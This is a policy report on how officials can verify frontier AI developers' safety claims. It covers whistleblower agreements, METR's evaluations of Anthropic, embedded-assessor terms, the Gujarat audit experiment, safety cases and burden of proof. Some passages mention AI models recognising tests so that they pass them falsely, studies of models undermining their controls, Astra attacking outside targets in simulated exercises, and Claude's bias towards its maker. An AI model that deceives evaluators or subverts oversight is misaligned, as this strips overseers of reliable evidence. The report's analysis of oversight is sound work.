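All this evidence concerns past events that an investigator could check against accounts, invoices or witnesses. It therefore supports giving extra weight to an AI researcher who reports that a company altered a test result. No comparable research shows that whistleblowers are good at predicting disasters.

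### Agreements that keep leavers quiet

Officials can learn something from former employees' silence only if those employees are free to speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade those who signed it to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused to sign and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

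Before then, officials could take almost no reassurance from the lack of complaints by former OpenAI staff, because people who left had a large financial reason to say nothing, whether they were alarmed or content.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

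Confidentiality agreements remain common, and companies have legitimate reasons to use them, such as protecting trade secrets and the details of dangerous capabilities. A former employee who says only that people no longer check code "that carefully" may be withholding examples because of such an agreement, and an official can offer to hear them in private. American trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially".

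### Whistleblower law in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, partly meets the requests in the 2024 letter. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

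These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and even if he did, the law would not have covered a post on X. He would also have struggled to name a specific danger, because he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

In the European Union, whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken, and employers could not make staff waive the protection.

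Whistleblowers can earn rewards mainly through securities law. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, and it forbids agreements that stop people from reporting to it. An employee who could prove that a developer had misled investors about its safety tests might qualify. One of the New York bills would reward whistleblowers more directly, by giving them a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

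A reward like this gives an employee a reason to exaggerate, but it pays only if the authorities prove a violation, so inventing one is a poor way to make money. Someone with a sincere forecast but no violation to report would get nothing. A bigger problem may be that the reward is too small. If a whistleblower received 20% of a $1 million fine, the $200,000 would mean little to a researcher with several million dollars in unvested shares. The people who know most about a frontier model often have the most to lose, and a share of a city's fines is unlikely to make up for that loss.

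## What do outside checks find, and what makes a checker independent?

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in a private version it showed to the evaluator METR. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

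METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with Anthropic's own estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, a finding nobody could have reached from Anthropic's published report alone.

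### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was doing a larger study at the company at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

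Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

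This ratio depends heavily on the earlier period. Suppose the score rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's early scores understated its progress and the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.4 even though the later rate is the same. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it said an understated baseline was one possible reason for the lower ratio.

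The study also shows how far staff impressions can differ from measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this estimate measures something different, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

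Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

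Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it also protects a commercial advantage. An official can still learn a lot from the report, because people outside the company saw the evidence and published a conclusion under their own names. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Anyone deciding between 1.3 and 3 would have needed the evidence Anthropic removed.

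News reports can also omit the qualifications on an outside finding. The summary of an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding concerned well-specified tasks.

### Accounts that held up

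Several developer statements have held up, at least partly, when outsiders checked them. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or of Anthropic itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis.

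The UK AI Security Institute confirmed a rating that a developer might have had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for their hacking ability, which warned of danger but also advertised what the models could do. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, and said this supported OpenAI's rating. The result is weak evidence of how a well-defended company would fare, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute's earlier simulated exercises had reflected less well on OpenAI, because Astra sometimes attacked outside targets.

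Other checks went against the developer. In May METR (2026) rejected the argument Anthropic made in a February report that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions weren't detailed enough. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

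METR found that the evidence did not justify calling the risk in February "low", but it did not find that the risk was high. An official should distinguish between these, because a developer can reach the right answer with a bad argument. By November, METR was measuring the kind of partial acceleration it had said the February report missed, which is some evidence that its objection was a good one.

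### Promises that change without notice

Developers also make claims about what they will do. Most large ones publish a safety framework, which says which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and asked whether a reader would learn about the changes between versions from the developer's own announcement.

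Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it. The study then calculated two rates:

strict rate = (unmentioned changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. It describes four properly, covers three by saying only that it has "updated its evaluation commitments", and leaves out the other three. Its strict rate is 60%, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, and its lenient rate is 30%, which counts only the omitted ones. The actual rates for revisions that came with an announcement were 64% and 30%.

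Developers weakened or removed commitments in 75% of their changes to existing ones. On the strict measure, they failed to properly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could test for it, so a single careless company does not explain it.

A developer may have good reason to weaken a commitment, such as when a test no longer works. The coding is also open to doubt, because a Claude model classified the commitments first, Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually, and no other person coded them independently. Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes from "unmentioned" to "partly announced", which made the developers look better.

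Developers could easily solve the problem by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Anthropic has done this for each revision of its main policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked one of those revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five. Without it, two of them would have counted as silent on the strict measure. xAI, by contrast, published no account of any of its four revisions. Under California law, developers must justify material changes, but the justification doesn't have to list them.

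### What each level of access can show

Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model and count how often it does something wrong. Evaluators can keep their questions secret so that developers can't train for them, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which secret tests narrowed the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

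Questioning a company's released models reveals nothing about its unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

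Internal records let an evaluator compare what a company says in public with what it believes in private, which is how METR found the 1.97 figure. But the evaluator then depends on the company's measurements. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on documents, written answers and interviews that the company supplied. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

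Inspectors who work inside the company can come across things they would not have known to request. An inspector who ate lunch with Boeing's test pilots, for example, might have heard about the slow reaction in the simulator. Embedded inspectors can also ask a second engineer whether the first one's answer was complete. But they still see only what their passes and passwords allow, and they may come to share the outlook of the people around them, as bank supervisors sometimes have.

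| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a released model | How often it misbehaves in the evaluator's own tests | Unreleased models, training, and tests the developer kept private |
| Internal records | Whether the public account matches the private one | Records the evaluator did not know to request, and errors in the company's measurements |
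| Staff inside the company | How people actually apply the rules, and which problems they discuss | Anything outside the agreed scope, and anything staff conceal |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice and recommend as a minimum for frontier AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The paper sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

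Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. No current audit of a frontier developer can therefore exclude deliberate deception, and an official who reads that a company "passed an independent audit" should ask which level the audit reached. The paper also recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

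Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would carry out the audits, so they have an interest in a larger market for auditing. That interest does not obviously explain why they admit that the best current audits reach only the bottom of the paper's scale.

### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies announced arrangements that autumn, but the details differ.

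Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, sets out the terms for METR's six researchers. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

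| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that its own risk teams use | A separate agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure on-site environment |
| Blocking or delaying a report | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
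| Comment on the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A category such as "confidential information" could cover nearly everything an assessor learns, so a company with the right to redact it can decide how much to withhold. Delay may matter more for AI than for most products, because if a finding about a model comes out three months late, customers may already be using its successor.

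Anthropic's terms look better, but they had not yet been fully tested when METR published its November reports. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from those reports, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The terms for an October review were stricter still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms are improving, but there is no evidence yet that Anthropic will accept an unwelcome report under the narrow categories.

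NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

The assessments are short and specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or later models. Apollo planned to look at training, evaluations and internal use.

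Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

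As a rough illustration, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model learned to undermine its controls during one of ten stages of training, each equally likely. If Apollo examines one stage thoroughly and finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall only to about 18%. If Apollo could examine all ten stages, with an 80% chance of catching the problem if it existed, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 5%. A press release could describe either result as "independent assessors found no evidence of subversion".

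Outsiders know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits. Without it, the public might not have learned how little a clean result meant until the spring, if at all.

### Can METR be independent of the companies it checks?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though the company supplied free tokens for using its models. METR says several other large developers have also given it access and tokens. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke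 whatever authority METR has.

METR's published work is partial evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. METR said in May that Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion, and in November that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish either statement. Both go against the interests of a company METR depends on for access, so they deserve considerable weight, and more than METR's favourable findings.

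Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer. An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it never takes a fee. The need for good relations affected the design of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a "silent exit" option, which let it drop out without a public announcement. All four took part, but if companies with something to hide can leave quietly, a series of such reports will make the industry look better than it is.

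### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes an auditor honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. In the ordinary system, each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

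In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before.

| | Ordinary system | New rules |
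|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate above the usual price |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Independent technicians, who repeated a random sample of the readings |
| What the auditor earned for accuracy | Nothing | A bonus in the second year, based on those repeat readings |

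Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

An ordinary audit therefore gave the regulator almost no useful information. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 59 did not. If the seven plants that auditors reported were all real violators, 52 of the 93 plants they passed were also over the limit. A regulator who knew nothing else about a plant should have put the chance that it complied at 41% before reading a favourable audit and 44% after. The likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.13, lower than that of the hypothetical assurance from a developer that faced no penalty for lying.

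Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. If this reduction had applied evenly to the example above, about 10 of the 52 false passes would have remained, and a favourable audit would have raised the regulator's belief from 41% to about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. The difference therefore was not due to the new system attracting more honest people.

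Plants also polluted less under the new rules. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions typically varied between plants by 100 units, this would be an average fall of 21 units. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the source of the money and the repeat readings each contributed to the improvement.

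### What carries over to AI

AI developers mostly still have the powers that Gujarat's plants had. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. It defines an independent verification organisation as a licensed body of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues want a common fund to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates, without leaving taxpayers to bear the cost. They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they too might benefit, but the Gujarat result supports separating payment from evaluation.

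Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators than for auditors in Gujarat, where the regulator had many to choose from. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and METR, the best known, already works with several leading developers. A regulator could still assign evaluators by lot from a short list, or at least stop companies from dismissing one whose findings they disliked.

A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests without knowing the results, which would be a fairly good equivalent of repeat readings. To learn whether evaluators miss things, a regulator could give them models with planted faults and pay a bonus for finding them. This would work for faults that somebody knows how to plant, but the regulator would learn little about an evaluator's ability to foresee a new kind of danger.

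In AI, an evaluator's need for access may threaten its independence more than money does. METR refuses fees from the company it assesses but cannot work without that company's data. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator with more access and punish a critical one by narrowing the scope of its assessment. In the experiment, plants had to let in whichever auditor the lottery sent. A central fund would take the fee out of an AI developer's control, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access unless the law guaranteed it.

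Gujarat's plants also had reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could order serious offenders to close. A truthful report on an AI model will change less if nobody has the power to act on it.

Kalkar and colleagues also warn that an AI evaluation should apply only to a particular version of a system, used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, just as an emission reading applies to one chimney. A favourable finding on an earlier model is therefore not proof that the developer as a whole is safe, even if the developer cites it that way.

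### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

Some industries require the maker or operator to put its whole argument for safety in one document, called a safety case. It states a main claim, such as "this reactor is safe enough to operate", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A critic can then challenge a particular step, which is much easier than challenging a general assurance.

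Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in October and November, has this form. In the August edition, Anthropic used eight numbered claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models was limited. Claim 3 is that a severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic based this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it had trained the new models, and its alignment tests. It judged that each of these grounds alone showed only that the fault was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

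Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a sound model would always pass each of the four checks and a faulty one would pass each with a probability of one in three. A faulty model would then pass all four once in 81 times, and an official who began with a 10% suspicion that the model was faulty should end with about 0.14% after four passes. If there is also a 10% chance that a faulty model recognises it is being tested and passes everything, it would pass all four about 11% of the time. The official's suspicion should then fall only to about 1.2%, roughly nine times as high. Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

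A safety case is useful only if its writers are prepared to discover that the system is unsafe. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The year before, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case that rated this kind of fire as improbable.

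*The Nimrod Review*, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government, found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the task. Neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ, the company it had hired as an independent adviser, checked the work properly.

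QinetiQ's failure is a reason not to assume that work has been checked because a second party signed it off. QinetiQ was a separate company with real expertise, but it approved work it had not examined closely. The Nimrod's safety case could also have been flawed without anyone lying, because someone who is asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and can fill many pages with it.

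AI developers face the same temptation, particularly when a release date is close. Anthropic published its August report after it began supplying Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers. The company may have worked through the argument before the release, since the report also describes a review before staff start using a model. A regulator could find out by asking for the drafts, the date of the release decision and the name of anyone who argued against it. It could also ask what result would have stopped the release, and whether the company had written that down beforehand.

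The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but Anthropic trained Claude, and Claude models have shown a measurable bias towards the company. A stronger test would be to pay an outside team with the same access to the evidence to write the case that the model is not safe enough. If someone had done that for the Nimrod, they would have started with the hazards that BAE had left open.

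## Who should carry the burden of proof, and what should follow a false claim?

Outside checks often leave a regulator unsure whether a model is safe, but the regulator still has to decide whether the developer may release it. In that situation, the model stays off the market if the developer carries the burden of proof and goes on sale if the government does.

Who carries the burden of proof once made a great difference in American drug law. In September 1960 a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. The company insisted that thalidomide was safe, but Frances Kelsey, the doctor reviewing the application, kept replying that its evidence was incomplete, and each reply restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe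 birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a maker now has to wait until the agency agrees that its evidence is good enough.

### A threshold for restricting a model

Suppose a restriction would cost society *C* and prevent a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The restriction is worth its cost when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

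*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the restriction costs $1 billion and the loss would be $50 billion, the threshold is a 2% chance of the loss. A regulator who thinks the chance is 10% should restrict the model unless the developer's evidence lowers that estimate to 2%. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 2% is 1 to 49, so the evidence must be 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4, times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not.

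| What the developer offers | Chance of seeing it if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Ratio | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assurance that every developer gives | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| An assurance with no penalty for lying | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 8.6% |
| An assurance with a penalty | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| A pass in an audit that has proved good at finding planted faults | 90% | 15% | 6 | 1.8% |

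These percentages are invented, but cheap talk would fail with any realistic ones. Even if every developer with a safe model gave the assurance, it would be strong enough evidence only if no more than about 18% of developers with unsafe models gave it too. Under cheap talk, the other 82% would have little reason to withhold it unless they feared a disaster with their own models.

### What the rule leaves out

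The simple version assumes a restriction prevents the whole loss. If attackers could do half the damage with a rival's model, restricting this one saves only $25 billion, and the threshold doubles to 4%. The rule also works only if *C* includes the benefits people lose, such as delayed medical research. If those benefits were worth another $2 billion, the original threshold would rise from 2% to 6%.

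The possibility of irreversible harm, however, favors caution. A regulator can lift a restriction next month, but nobody can recall an open model once strangers have copied it, or bring back people killed in an attack. This makes a short pause attractive if a test could settle the question. Suppose a month's pause costs $80 million and the test is always right. A regulator who puts the risk at 1% would otherwise allow the release and face an expected loss of $500 million. With the pause, the expected cost is $90 million, made up of $80 million for the delay and a 1% chance of imposing the $1 billion restriction. Pausing is better than releasing immediately when *p*(*L* − *C*) is more than $80 million, which here means *p* is above about 0.16%. A less reliable test would raise that threshold.

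The hardest problem is that people disagree about the probability, *p*. Suppose the threshold is 2%. If a developer estimates *p* at 1% and a critic estimates it at 20%, the decision depends on which of them the regulator believes. If they estimate 5% and 30%, the decision is the same either way, because both figures are above the threshold. Officials should therefore estimate the threshold before they debate the probability.

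### Who must prove what under each law

Drug regulation is the clearest example of placing the burden of proof on the maker, which must show through trials that its drug is safe and effective. No U.S. law now in force requires the same of frontier AI developers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. It does not require them to persuade anyone that the model is safe (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the public cannot see these summaries. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

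Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would get unredacted documents and report whether the developer had substantially complied with its publication and framework duties. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it faithfully. The developer would also choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, although the bill forbade any payment that depended on the result.

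The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. The companies don't need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

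Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The revision Anthropic promised concerned wording that would have overridden some state laws.

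| Regime | Who must show what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The maker must prove safety and effectiveness before sale | In force |
| California SB 53 | The developer must publish and follow its framework; the state must prove a violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor must report whether the developer complied | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
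| EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks; the Commission can investigate | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The developer must win approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government can evaluate and block models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Proposal |
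| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended acts that harm others | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, not introduced |

A court could read Anthropic's wording in two ways. It might require the government to prove that a catastrophe is more than 50% likely to happen soon. In the example with a 2% threshold, the government would then have to allow many releases that weren't worth the risk. Or the court might require proof that a serious risk exists, and accept good evidence of a 5% chance. The word "imminent" makes the second reading harder, since a dangerous model might do no harm for a year. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a demanding standard because it had lost two products for almost three weeks under an order that no court had reviewed.

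An approval rule has the opposite weakness. Drug regulators can require a trial because researchers can count how many patients recover, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will help cause a catastrophe. So an approval agency might refuse nearly everything or, under pressure, accept the kind of paperwork that preceded the loss of the Nimrod.

### Should an assurance need more proof than a warning?

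After vetoing California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that governments "trust but verify", using an industry's expertise but having someone independent check its safety claims. It drew on the examples of the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents had recorded the risks of climate change, though it did not accuse AI developers of the same motives. SB 53 adopted much of the report's advice on publication and whistleblowers, but it requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

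The threshold supports requiring stronger proof for assurances than for warnings. In the example, wrongly believing an assurance risks $50 billion, while wrongly believing a warning wastes $1 billion. The developer also has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests, so it can produce evidence more easily than anyone else.

The objection is that a warning nobody can verify may also justify very costly rules, because whoever gives the warning can make the loss as large as they like. If *L* is $100 trillion, the threshold for a $1 billion restriction falls to 0.001%, and no existing test could show that a model's risk is lower than that. A regulator who accepted every such figure would have to restrict every model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this problem and quoted an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary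 but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. They recommended asking how much danger a model adds beyond existing technology, such as search engines.

Yet some of their own evidence of growing danger consisted of developers' warnings. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and a similar one from Anthropic about weapons. Such warnings can double as advertising. (The report also cited a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which is better evidence because someone measured it.)

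A regulator can apply the same arithmetic to warnings. Suppose an official initially estimates the risk at 0.5%. To raise that estimate to the 2% threshold, a warning would have to be about four times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Suppose developers would give a warning 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. That warning is only twice as likely if the model is unsafe, so it should raise the official's estimate to about 1%. This is too low to justify the $1 billion restriction but well above the 0.16% that would justify a month's pause for testing. An unverified warning will often justify a test but seldom a lasting ban.

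Regulators should still place the heavier burden of proof on assurances when a release could cause great and irreversible harm. For a model that can only draft letters, *L* is small, and regulators have little reason to demand proof of either kind.

### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

American officials had to decide what to do about two of Anthropic's models before anyone could settle the claims about them. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

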